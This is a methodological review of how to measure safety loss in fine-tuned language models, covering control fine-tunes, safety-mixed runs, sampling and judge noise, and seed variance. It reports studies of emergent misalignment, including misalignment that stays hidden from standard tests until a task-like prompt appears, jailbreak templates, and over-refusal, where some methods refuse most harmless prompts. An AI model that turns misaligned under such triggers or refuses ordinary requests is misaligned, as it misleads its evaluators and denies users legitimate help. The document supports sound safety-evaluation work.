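Even a shared seed would not rule out training randomness, because a different shared seed could produce a different gap between the same two datasets. The batches may also have differed. Domingues and colleagues set the batch size in tokens, so a control with longer answers would have had fewer examples per batch and more updates. These problems matter little for the overall average, which covers 104 pairs of runs, but much more for a claim about one model and one dataset, such as Ministral and secure code, which depends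 on a single pair.

### When the answers differ in length

A mismatch in answer length misled Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, until they noticed it. They wanted to know how easily a model moves in and out of emergent misalignment. Using 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. They also ran the opposite order. During training, they regularly tested the model on eight harmless questions, with 50 responses to each.

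Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky answers, which made it misaligned, but it recovered after training on about 40 examples of safe advice. It then stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky answers again. These results at first seemed to show that a little good data can undo emergent misalignment and protect against its return.

Rao and colleagues then found that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar and repeated the training, the realigned model became misaligned again after further training on risky advice. The apparent protection had depended on the difference in length, which was unrelated to the safety of the advice.

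They write in their abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. Their results support the narrower claim that the recovery was no longer permanent, but provide less evidence that it became slower. They also report no repeated training seeds, so some of the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance.

These results also don't explain why length mattered. Longer answers provide more training per example and may also teach a more careful style. Shortening an answer can remove warnings and explanations, so even the length-matched comparison may have changed more than length. A team can at least detect a length difference before training by comparing the average number of tokens per answer in the two datasets.

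Rao and colleagues also tried a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Emergent misalignment mainly affected answers to harmless questions. Even with a matched control, therefore, results on harmless questions may not hold for refusal rates.

### When the control is itself unsafe

One objection to control fine-tunes is that the control's own training data can also weaken safety. If it does, the difference between the treated model and the control will understate the harm to users and may even hide it.

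Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' datasets, then collected 400 responses from each model to the eight standard questions.

| Model | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 0% |
| Trained on insecure code | 1.8% to 5.2% |
| Trained on educational insecure code | 4.5% to 8.0% |

Comparison with the original checkpoint shows that training on insecure code and training on the educational control both produced some misaligned answers. Compared only with the control, training on insecure code would look harmless or even slightly beneficial. This apparent benefit is weakly supported because the 400 responses cover only eight questions, and Nadaf concludes only that the test did not distinguish the two kinds of training.

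Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several benign datasets, and the resulting models scored as misaligned on the usual evaluation. After reading the responses by hand, they argued that the evaluation overestimates emergent misalignment. This is a reason to keep the control fine-tune. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both fine-tuned models, those mistakes largely cancel in the difference between their scores, but they remain in any comparison with the original checkpoint.

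The best reply to the objection is to report the scores of all three models, so that readers can see whether the control has also become less safe.

Dubiński and colleagues made such a comparison in a study of inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data to explain away bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing the model as a "malicious, evil assistant". The model still gave misaligned answers when tested with innocent system prompts, such as one calling it a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model didn't, so the test prompts alone weren't responsible. A model trained on secure code didn't either, so training on code wasn't enough to cause the misalignment.

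The secure-code model was trained without the malicious system prompt, so it differed from the treated model in both code and prompt. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the misalignment came from the insecure code and how much from the instruction to be evil. A fourth model, trained on secure code with the malicious prompt, would help to separate the two effects.

More than one control is often necessary because each tests something different. For example, Nadaf calculated how strongly the first weight update would push the model towards a misaligned answer and away from an aligned one, using 75 groups of test prompts. The update from insecure code pushed harder than the update from the same code with an educational request in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they had in common.

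The result changes with other controls. On a scale where a random update scores almost zero, insecure code scored 0.0192 and ordinary chat data scored 0.0233. A team that used chat data as its only control would conclude that insecure code was the safer of the two, while a team that used the random update would conclude that both were harmful. These scores measure a tendency at the start of training rather than the behaviour of a finished model, and Nadaf used only one model. Still, they are a good reason to name the control in any claim about data. An experiment can test whether "insecure code weakens safety more than the same code requested for teaching", but "insecure code weakens safety" doesn't specify the comparison.

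## Controlled comparisons: the fine-tuned model against a safety-mixed run

A safety-mixed run uses the same task data and recipe as the fine-tune under study, plus some safety examples, usually harmful requests answered with refusals. Comparing the two models shows how much of the safety loss the extra examples prevent and how much they reduce helpfulness and task performance. In König and colleagues' notation, the treatment a is the safety data, and ∅ is fine-tuning on the task data alone.

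### Safety examples have an effect of their own

Comparing a task-only fine-tune with a safety-mixed run can't establish that the task data reduced safety. Suppose the original checkpoint refuses 95% of harmful requests, the task-only fine-tune also refuses 95%, and the safety-mixed run refuses 98%. The mixed run is three points better, but the task data didn't lower the refusal rate. To find out whether safety fell, researchers also need to test the original checkpoint or a control fine-tune.

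In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of safety examples without any task data. Zhang used LoRA to fine-tune three small models on sets of 130 examples, most of which had 100 refusals and 30 ordinary answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 57.8% of 320 test requests before fine-tuning, 64.1% after training on refusals that appealed to a list of rules, and 74.4% after training on more direct refusals. Both training sets used the same requests, so the wording of the answers mattered at least as much as training on refusals at all.

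### Adding or substituting

A team can either add safety examples to the task data or substitute them for some of it. The following table shows the options for a dataset of 10,000 task examples, with one epoch of training and a batch size of 20.

| Run | Task examples | Safety examples | Neutral examples | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Safety added | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 525 |
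| Safety substituted | 9,500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Neutral added | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 525 |

Adding 500 safety examples means 5% more data and 25 more updates. Replacing 500 task examples with them keeps training the same length, but the model then sees 5% less task data. That could lower its task accuracy, and could also reduce the safety loss if the task data caused it.

In one comparison, Zhang replaced 20 of the 30 ordinary answers in a set with passages in which the assistant describes its own identity and values. Llama's refusal rate was 67.8% with the original set and 63.7% with the modified one. The identity passages may have weakened refusals, or the ordinary answers they replaced may have been helping.

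The remedy is a third run that adds 500 neutral examples, meaning harmless requests with ordinary helpful answers. It has as many examples and updates as the run with added safety data, so the two differ only in the content of the additions. The benefit of the safety mix then splits into two parts:

mixed − task-only = (neutral − task-only) + (mixed − neutral)

Suppose the task-only model refuses 405 of 440 harmful prompts, the neutral-added model 408 and the safety-added model 416. Of the safety-added model's 11 extra refusals, 3 come from adding ordinary data and 8 from the safety content. A team that prefers substitution can make the same comparison by replacing 500 task examples with neutral ones. The neutral answers should be about as short as the refusals.

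Adding neutral data can have a large effect by itself. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in each of four fields. They repeated the training with 5% more data, drawn at random from ordinary answers to harmless requests. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions.

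| Harmful training data | Harmful data only | With 5% ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues call these additions safety data, but they need not contain any refusals. When the team selected examples to which misaligned models assigned especially low probability, the selection worked better after they removed refusals from it. A team that had added refusals without a neutral run could easily have credited the refusals with a benefit that ordinary answers also provide. Each figure comes from a single training run, though the direction was the same in all four fields. The results also concern emergent misalignment, whereas the Alpaca experiments showed that ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals.

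The choice of neutral examples also affects the results. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training caused fewer refusals of harmless requests when the mix included 248 harmless examples built around phrases from the harmful prompts than with about 22,000 Alpaca examples. Such lookalike examples teach a model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, so they are themselves a treatment. A random sample of everyday requests is a better choice for the neutral run.

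### The first safety-mixed experiments

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential experiment of this kind in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 20,000 instructions from Alpaca and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 harmful instructions with safe responses, mostly refusals, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used LoRA to train LLaMA-7B and two other models on each mixture.

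Without safety examples, the LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the team checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

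Bianchi and colleagues had no control run that added ordinary instructions in place of the safety examples. This is a minor weakness here, because 100 more ordinary instructions would have added only 0.5% to the 20,000 already in the training data and would probably have made little difference. A more important limit is that these LLaMA models had no earlier safety training. The experiment therefore showed that a few hundred safety examples can teach a model to refuse, but it did not test whether they can keep a safety-trained model from losing that ability during fine-tuning.

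Safety examples that used harmful questions ("How do I...?") protected the model less well against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than examples that used instructions did.

### When safety data makes a model less safe

Later work tested safety mixing on models that already had safety training, and the results were much less consistent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three such models on seven tasks, including maths, medical exam questions, coding and translation. They added roughly 70 to 100 safety examples, one for every 100 task examples, chosen at random from one of two public safety datasets. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests, averaged over the seven tasks and three benchmarks.

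| Model | Task data only | With BeaverTails | With Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% |

Examples from Aegis made all three models safer on average, and examples from BeaverTails made all three less safe. The extra training can't explain this difference, because both datasets added the same 1%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the largest changes, even though the table gives only one figure for each combination of model, task and dataset. With BeaverTails, Llama became less safe on six of the seven tasks, and on one of them its share of unsafe responses rose from 16.5% to 79.2%.

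One likely cause is that some of the "safety" examples weren't safe. Zhang and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails contains noisy or low-quality examples. They also show one bad safety example, without naming its dataset, in which the response goes along with a request for help slipping an insect into someone's food. The model they meant to fine-tune had refused the same request, so training on this example could have made it less careful.

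Selecting the safety examples more carefully helped. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the most reliable gains from examples that refuse harmful requests and cover many kinds of harm. When the DataRx team selected BeaverTails examples this way, Llama's share of unsafe responses was 27.9%, below the 59.2% for random examples but still above the 20.2% for task data alone. The team's own method chooses examples whose reference answer is much closer to a refusal than the model's own answer, as measured by the model's internal states. It reduced the share to 13.7%.

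In a separate experiment, the same team used an identical one-sentence refusal as the answer in every safety example. Requests that the original model had answered unsafely protected the model better than requests it already refused, so the choice of requests matters even when the answers are all the same.

"Safety-mixed" therefore covers different treatments. A team that used BeaverTails for its mixed run might have concluded that safety mixing doesn't work, but with Aegis it would have concluded that it does. A team making a claim about safety mixing should state the dataset, the amount and the method of selection, and should read a sample of the examples before training on them.

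### Matching the amount of safety data

Comparisons between kinds of safety data can also mislead if the amounts differ. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. For each harmful request, they told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They discarded any responses that a safety classifier marked as unsafe and trained the model on the rest, together with its own answers to harmless requests. This method repairs safety after other training rather than protecting it during training on a task, but comparisons still need matched amounts of data.

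In the main results, Lee and colleagues compared THINKSAFE with several other methods, each trained with its original settings. One of these, SafePath, teaches the model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a short safety reminder. SafePath used only 400 examples in that comparison, but Lee and colleagues later trained it on the same, much larger set of prompts as THINKSAFE. The safety score in the table is the average of three harmful-response rates and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better.

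| Training of Qwen3-8B | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None (original checkpoint) | 19.6 |
| SafePath, original 400 examples | 20.7 |
| SafePath, same prompts as THINKSAFE | 11.5 |
| THINKSAFE | 4.5 |

THINKSAFE's lead over SafePath shrinks from 16 points to 7 when the prompts are matched. SafePath, which appeared useless in the original comparison, then clearly improves the model. More than half of THINKSAFE's original lead therefore came from the prompts, either because there were more of them or because they were better chosen. Lee and colleagues ran this check only against SafePath and on one model, so the gaps with the other methods may also partly reflect the amount of data.

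### The safety mix as a positive control

A run with a strong safety mix can also serve as a positive control, which is a treatment that should produce an effect if the test works. If a team finds no difference between the original checkpoint and the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning may be harmless, or the test may be unable to detect a change, for instance because the judge labels almost everything a refusal. If the safety-mixed run doesn't improve the score either, the team should suspect the test.

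The mix itself may also have failed, so the team needs evidence that it works elsewhere. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), adding 500 safe examples to a partly harmful news-classification dataset left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a harm score of 84.5 out of 100 on one benchmark. A method that restricts how far training can change safety-related words brought the score down to 1.0 on the same benchmark, so the test was clearly able to detect a large improvement that the safety mix didn't produce.

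DataRx reports a similar case. After fine-tuning on translation, Llama gave unsafe responses to 14.0% of harmful requests, and none of the 14 safety mixes brought this below 10.6%. When the task was commonsense reasoning, the rate on the same benchmarks fell from 16.5% to 0.6%, so the benchmarks could detect improvement. The safety examples apparently had little effect alongside translation data.

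This kind of positive control has two limitations. If the fine-tuned model already refuses all 440 prompts, no safety mix can raise its score, and the team needs harder prompts. A test that detects improvement may also fail to detect a decline. The team can check for this by fine-tuning another copy of the model on openly harmful examples.

The data added in a mixed run can also hide misalignment from the standard test without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in several proportions, training at least three seeds for each. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The test prompts for a mixed run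 should therefore include some that resemble the task data.

### Over-refusal and task accuracy

Every run in the comparison also needs figures for over-refusal (the refusal rate on harmless requests) and accuracy on the fine-tuning task, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Lee and colleagues' results for the smallest Qwen3 model show how much the ranking can depend on these two figures. DirectRefusal is a rival method that trains a model to refuse harmful requests immediately, with almost no reasoning.

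| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Harmful responses, average of three tests | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original checkpoint) | 62.6% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 30.7% | 83.6% | 40.6% |
| THINKSAFE | 37.4% | 6.4% | 44.0% |

Much of DirectRefusal's apparent safety is indiscriminate refusal, since it refused more than four-fifths of the harmless prompts. A comparison on harmful requests alone makes it look like the better method.

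Harmless examples in the mix can reduce over-refusal, but they usually make the model somewhat less safe. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on safety data refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks cut this to between 14% and 17%, but raised the success rate of real jailbreaks by 3 to 5 percentage points. Changing the wording of the safety examples can also help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found fewer false refusals when the training answers gave the reasons for declining without an explicit refusal, and this held for safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. Over-refusal also varies between training seeds, so a small difference between two mixes may be due to chance.

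Comparisons also need to measure task accuracy, because a method can preserve safety simply by preventing the model from learning. The DataRx mixes usually changed accuracy by no more than about two points, although Mistral's maths score fell from 54.4% to 50.3% with random BeaverTails examples. In the news-classification experiment, the simple safety mix had a harm score of 84.5 and accuracy of 90.8%, while an existing defence called Lisa had a harm score of only 13.5 but accuracy of 79.4%.

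## Repeated evaluation of one model: sampling, hardware and judge noise

Scores contain noise whichever baseline a team chooses. Researchers measure this noise by evaluating the same model several times without changing its weights. Any variation in the scores then comes from random sampling of the model's output, hardware arithmetic or the judge.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

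pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose an answer could plausibly begin only with "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), which has a score of 2, or "Sure", which has a score of 1. The model starts with "Sure" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 19% at 0.7 and 3% at 0.3. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

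A sampling seed fixes the random draws. Unlike a training seed, it changes the model's answers but not the model.

### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but the same prompt can produce different answers because of rounding. A computer that keeps three significant figures would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Real chips keep more figures, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

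The order of addition changes because servers process several requests together in a batch. GPU routines split up a sum differently depending on the size of the batch, and the tiny differences then carry through the model's layers (*LLM-42*, 2026). Rounding alone does not fully explain the variation, because the routines can give identical results every time for a batch of fixed shape (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). A user sees variation because the request lands in a different batch each time, depending on how busy the server is. The differences matter only when the top two tokens have almost the same score, but after one token changes, the rest of the answer can go a different way.

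Thinking Machines has written routines whose results don't depend on the batch. With them, Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 62%, or 34% in a later version. The type and number of GPUs and the numerical precision can also change greedy outputs, according to work that *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarises. A team should therefore use the same GPU setup and precision for both models.

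### How often the label changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often such variation changes a safety label. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label.

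| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These figures are higher than the flip rate between two runs would be, because a prompt counts if even one of its five responses differs from the rest. A prompt that a model fulfils 20% of the time would give mixed labels in 67% of sets of five responses, but in only 32% of pairs. Larsen also counted changes between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 responses to each prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels. The share fell to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

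Label stability also varied by topic. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of 112 prompts about copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of 15 prompts about self-harm. A benchmark with many borderline topics will therefore give less repeatable labels than one with few.

Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge rather than the model. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently each time. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical responses to 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of them. Judge noise therefore explains at least 9 of that model's 81 unstable prompts at temperature 0. The true number may be much higher, since a judge equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts would produce about 51 mixed labels by itself. For Llama, however, the judge gave mixed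 labels for only 1 of 643 prompts with identical responses.

A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the responses of two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses, but the refusal rate was 87.0% according to Llama and 80.4% according to Claude. A team that changed judges between its two tests could record a drop of more than six points in the refusal rate of an unchanged model.

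Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable. This is fair for individual prompts, since at temperature 1 a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common of five labels for only 90.3% of them. But a refusal rate is an average over hundreds of prompts, and Larsen doesn't report how much that average varied between seeds.

### Why the average moves less than the labels

In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) did measure how far the average moved. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts, to see whether using fewer experts weakens refusals. They first reran the unchanged models to estimate the noise.

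The study used greedy decoding and 472 harmful requests, each presented plainly and in two jailbreak templates. It ran each of seven models once, then four more times with the prompts in a different order, which changed the batches. Comparing each rerun with the model's first run, separately for each of the three prompt formats, gave 84 comparisons. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled each response as safe or harmful.

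In these reruns, up to 12.5% of prompts changed label, but the share of harmful responses never moved by more than 2.75 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. In one rerun of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 17 responses went from safe to harmful and 19 went from harmful to safe, so the share moved by only 0.4 points.

If nothing has really changed, each flip is like a coin toss, equally likely to go in either direction. With F flips among n prompts, the net change then has

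mean = 0 and standard deviation = √F / n

If 12% of 440 prompts flip, F is about 53 and the standard deviation of the net change is about 7 prompts, or 1.7 percentage points. If 5% flip, the standard deviation is 1.1 points. The 440-prompt example had 31 flips, which gives a standard deviation of between five and six prompts. The observed net change of 13 prompts is more than twice that, so random flips alone are unlikely to explain it.

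The exact McNemar test applies the same reasoning by calculating how often coin tosses would divide the flips at least as unevenly as observed. Four of the 84 reruns had a p-value below 0.05, close to the 4.2 expected by chance, so the test handled this kind of noise well.

The 2.75-point figure isn't a general limit, though. With a different judge, the largest change in the same reruns was 3.39 points. DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which was not among the seven models, happened to score unusually high on its first run, and all four reruns were lower by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Using four experts per token instead of six seemed to reduce harmful responses by 0.6 points compared with the first run, but increased them by 1.2 points compared with the average of all five runs. Both changes are small, but their direction depended on the choice of baseline, which is a good reason to repeat the test on the original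 checkpoint as well as on the fine-tuned model.

Repeating exactly the same job can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with all its experts in place, on modified serving software, and the model reproduced all 944 of its responses to two further jailbreak templates. Changing the order of the prompts produced 60 flips with one template and 22 with the other.

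### When the variation doesn't cancel

The coin-toss calculation assumes that responses to different prompts vary independently. In another experiment, at temperature 0.7, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the same sampling seed for every prompt in a run, so the prompts shared their random draws. The unchanged Qwen1.5-MoE model gave harmful responses to 53.8%, 49.6% and 39.0% of the prompts in three runs. With independent draws, the standard deviation from sampling would have been at most 2.3 points.

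The comparison between the two versions of the model was still valid because both used the same seed in each run. Using fewer experts raised the harmful share by 17.2, 16.5 and 17.6 points in the three runs. But a team that tested the original checkpoint with one seed shared across all prompts, and the fine-tuned model with another, could have measured a 15-point change even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Giving each prompt its own seed avoids this problem.

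Noise can also differ between the original and fine-tuned models. Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench five times at a temperature of 0.7 on each original model and on one fine-tuned version of it after each epoch. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was generally wider after fine-tuning. Their judge ran at temperature 0, so most of this variation probably came from the responses.

A likely reason is that, after fine-tuning, there are more prompts that the model refuses in some samples and complies with in others. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.21 at p = 0.70. Larsen's results fit this explanation, since prompts with higher compliance rates also had less stable labels. A team that estimates noise only from the original checkpoint will therefore probably underestimate it for the fine-tuned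 model.

Fraser and colleagues report a range rather than a standard error. The highest and lowest of five normally distributed scores are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, and the gap tends to widen with more runs.

### Judge error that is the same for both models

Judges also make mistakes that don't average out, however many prompts the team tests. Let θ be the true refusal rate, r the share of true refusals that the judge labels correctly, and c the share of compliant responses that it labels correctly. The measured refusal rate is then

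m = rθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

The first term is the refusals that the judge recognises, and the second is the compliant responses that it mistakes for refusals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relation in more general form. If r and c are the same for both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

change in m = (r + c − 1) × change in θ

With r = 98% and c = 85%, the multiplier is 0.83, so a true drop of 3 points would look like a drop of 2.5 points. Constant judge error therefore tends to make a real regression look smaller. If there is no real regression, it can produce an apparent one only by chance in a particular sample.

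### Judge error that changes with training

Fine-tuning can change the kind of response the judge has to label. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on several harmless datasets, including ARC, a set of school science questions with single-letter answers. They then tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks.

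Some of the models trained on ARC had overfit to its answer format and answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. For the versions of each model with the best ARC scores, the measured share of harmful responses rose from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen3-4B. At least part of this apparent loss of safety was a lost ability to write coherent answers. Under the SORRY-Bench rule, the same single-letter answers would count as refusals.

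Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the responses alongside the safety score. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, in this case GPT-2, and high values can indicate incoherent answers. Reading a sample of the responses is another simple check.

The choice of judge also affected the conclusions when the answers were coherent. Between the first and fifth epochs of training on Alpaca, Llama-3.2-1B often became less harmful according to Llama Guard but more compliant according to the SORRY-Bench judge. Both judges could be right, since a compliant answer need not be harmful. The conclusions also depended on the prompts. After training on school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful responses than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but more on a set of prompts from BeaverTails.

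A much smaller shift in judge error could explain the whole drop in the 440-prompt example. Suppose both models actually refuse 418 requests, but the fine-tuned model words its refusals in a less familiar way, so the judge recognises 95% of them instead of 98%. The error rates in the table are assumptions.

| | Original checkpoint | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| True refusals | 418 | 418 |
| Refusals the judge recognises | 98%, or 409.6 | 95%, or 397.1 |
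| Compliant responses it mistakes for refusals | 15% of 22, or 3.3 | 15% of 22, or 3.3 |
| Measured refusals | 413 (93.9%) | 400 (91.0%) |

The measured rate falls by 13 refusals, or about three points, although the true change is zero. In general, if θ stays the same,

change in m = θ × (change in r) − (1 − θ) × (change in c)

When the true refusal rate is 95%, a one-point change in r moves the score 19 times as far as a one-point change in c. For models that refuse almost everything, it therefore matters most how well the judge recognises each model's refusals. An error in the other direction could hide a real regression.

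The standard correction can make this problem worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating r and c from human labels and then solving the earlier equation for the true rate:

θ = (m + c − 1) / (r + c − 1)

If the team estimates r and c only on the original checkpoint and uses them for both models, the false drop grows from 2.9 to 3.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about applying one correction to models on which the judge behaves differently. A separate correction for each model would remove the false drop, but distinguishing 95% from 98% takes several hundred hand-labelled refusals per model. With only 440 prompts, labelling every response by hand may be simpler.

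Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured such a shift after removing experts from a model rather than fine-tuning it. When Qwen1.5-MoE used three experts per token instead of four, the share of its responses to one jailbreak that Llama Guard labelled harmful rose by 18.4 points. Two people labelled a sample without knowing which version had written each response, and the increase by their labels was 13.6 points. The gap arose because Llama Guard wrongly flagged 19.2% of responses before the change and 24.0% after it. It would have shown an increase of only about 9 points if its error rates had stayed constant.

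The extra errors came largely from partial answers, which became more common and were usually counted as harmful by Llama Guard. When the human labels also counted partial answers as harmful, the increase was 17.0 points. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the definition of harm. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Llama Guard found a significant increase of 6.6 points, but the human labels that excluded partial answers showed an increase of only 2.5 points, which was not significant.

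A team that can't label every response by hand should start with the prompts on which the judge's label changed between versions. For Qwen1.5-MoE, these accounted for 11.4 of the 13.6 points in the human estimate. The other 2.2 points came from prompts on which the judge gave both versions the same label, so a sample of those is worth checking too.

### A second training run

With unlimited responses and a perfect judge, repeated evaluation would give the exact refusal rate of one fine-tuned model on the test prompts. It would not measure the refusal rate of a model from a second training run. That run may produce a different model even with the same seed, because rounding differences also affect training. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites three studies in which such computational differences alone caused about as much variation as changing the seed.

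## Repeated training: how far safety scores move between seeds

To measure seed variance, researchers fine-tune the same checkpoint several times, changing only the training seed, and test the resulting models on the same prompts. If the models use greedy decoding or give many responses to each prompt, nearly all of the spread in scores comes from training. With one sampled response per prompt, the spread also includes sampling noise, which would appear even if a single model were tested repeatedly.

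### Five seeds of the same fine-tune

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds, and tested a checkpoint after each of five epochs. Safety fell in every case, as shown by a rise in compliance, but the size of the change depended on the seed. The largest difference between seeds was for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, where the compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

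A range of 9 points across five scores suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because five scores span about 2.3 standard deviations on average. Some of this is response noise, because the models answered at temperature 0.7. If the responses varied independently, that noise would have a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and removing that much would still leave a standard deviation of 3.3 points from the training seed.

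Even so, 3.9 points is too high as a typical figure, because it comes from the widest of at least 20 ranges (four combinations at five epochs each), and the widest of many ranges is wide partly by chance. If all 20 were independent and had the same true standard deviation, the widest would span about 4.1 standard deviations on average, not 2.3. A 9-point range would then imply a standard deviation of 2.2 points. This estimate is rough, since each run supplied five of the checkpoints, so the ranges aren't independent, and some combinations may vary more than others.

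Variation of this size can affect a study's conclusions. Averaged over five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models complied more often at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that researchers with only one fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion, as Fraser and colleagues point out.

### Why other experiments found smaller spreads

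Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to suppress refusal, then trained the models further to see whether refusals came back. They repeated one training run, reinforcement learning on an edited Qwen3-14B, five times. The five models refused 13, 14, 15, 15 and 16 of 100 harmful requests, a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

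The spread is probably small partly because this training hardly changed the model. The edited version refused 12% of the requests before the reinforcement learning and about 15% afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset raised the same model's refusal rate from 12% to 86%, but Glass and colleagues didn't repeat that run. They describe the variation between runs as small relative to the effects they report. That is reasonable for a change of 74 points, but 1.1 points could seriously underestimate how much the supervised runs would vary between seeds.

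Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value, or from 0.7 to 3.3 points here. Fraser and colleagues' figure of 2.2 points lies within this interval, so the two experiments don't clearly disagree.

In this case, the choice of prompts added more uncertainty than the seed. Glass and colleagues resampled the 100 prompts and obtained a 95% interval of 8% to 21% for the refusal rate in their main run, while the rate across the repeated runs ranged only from 13% to 16%.

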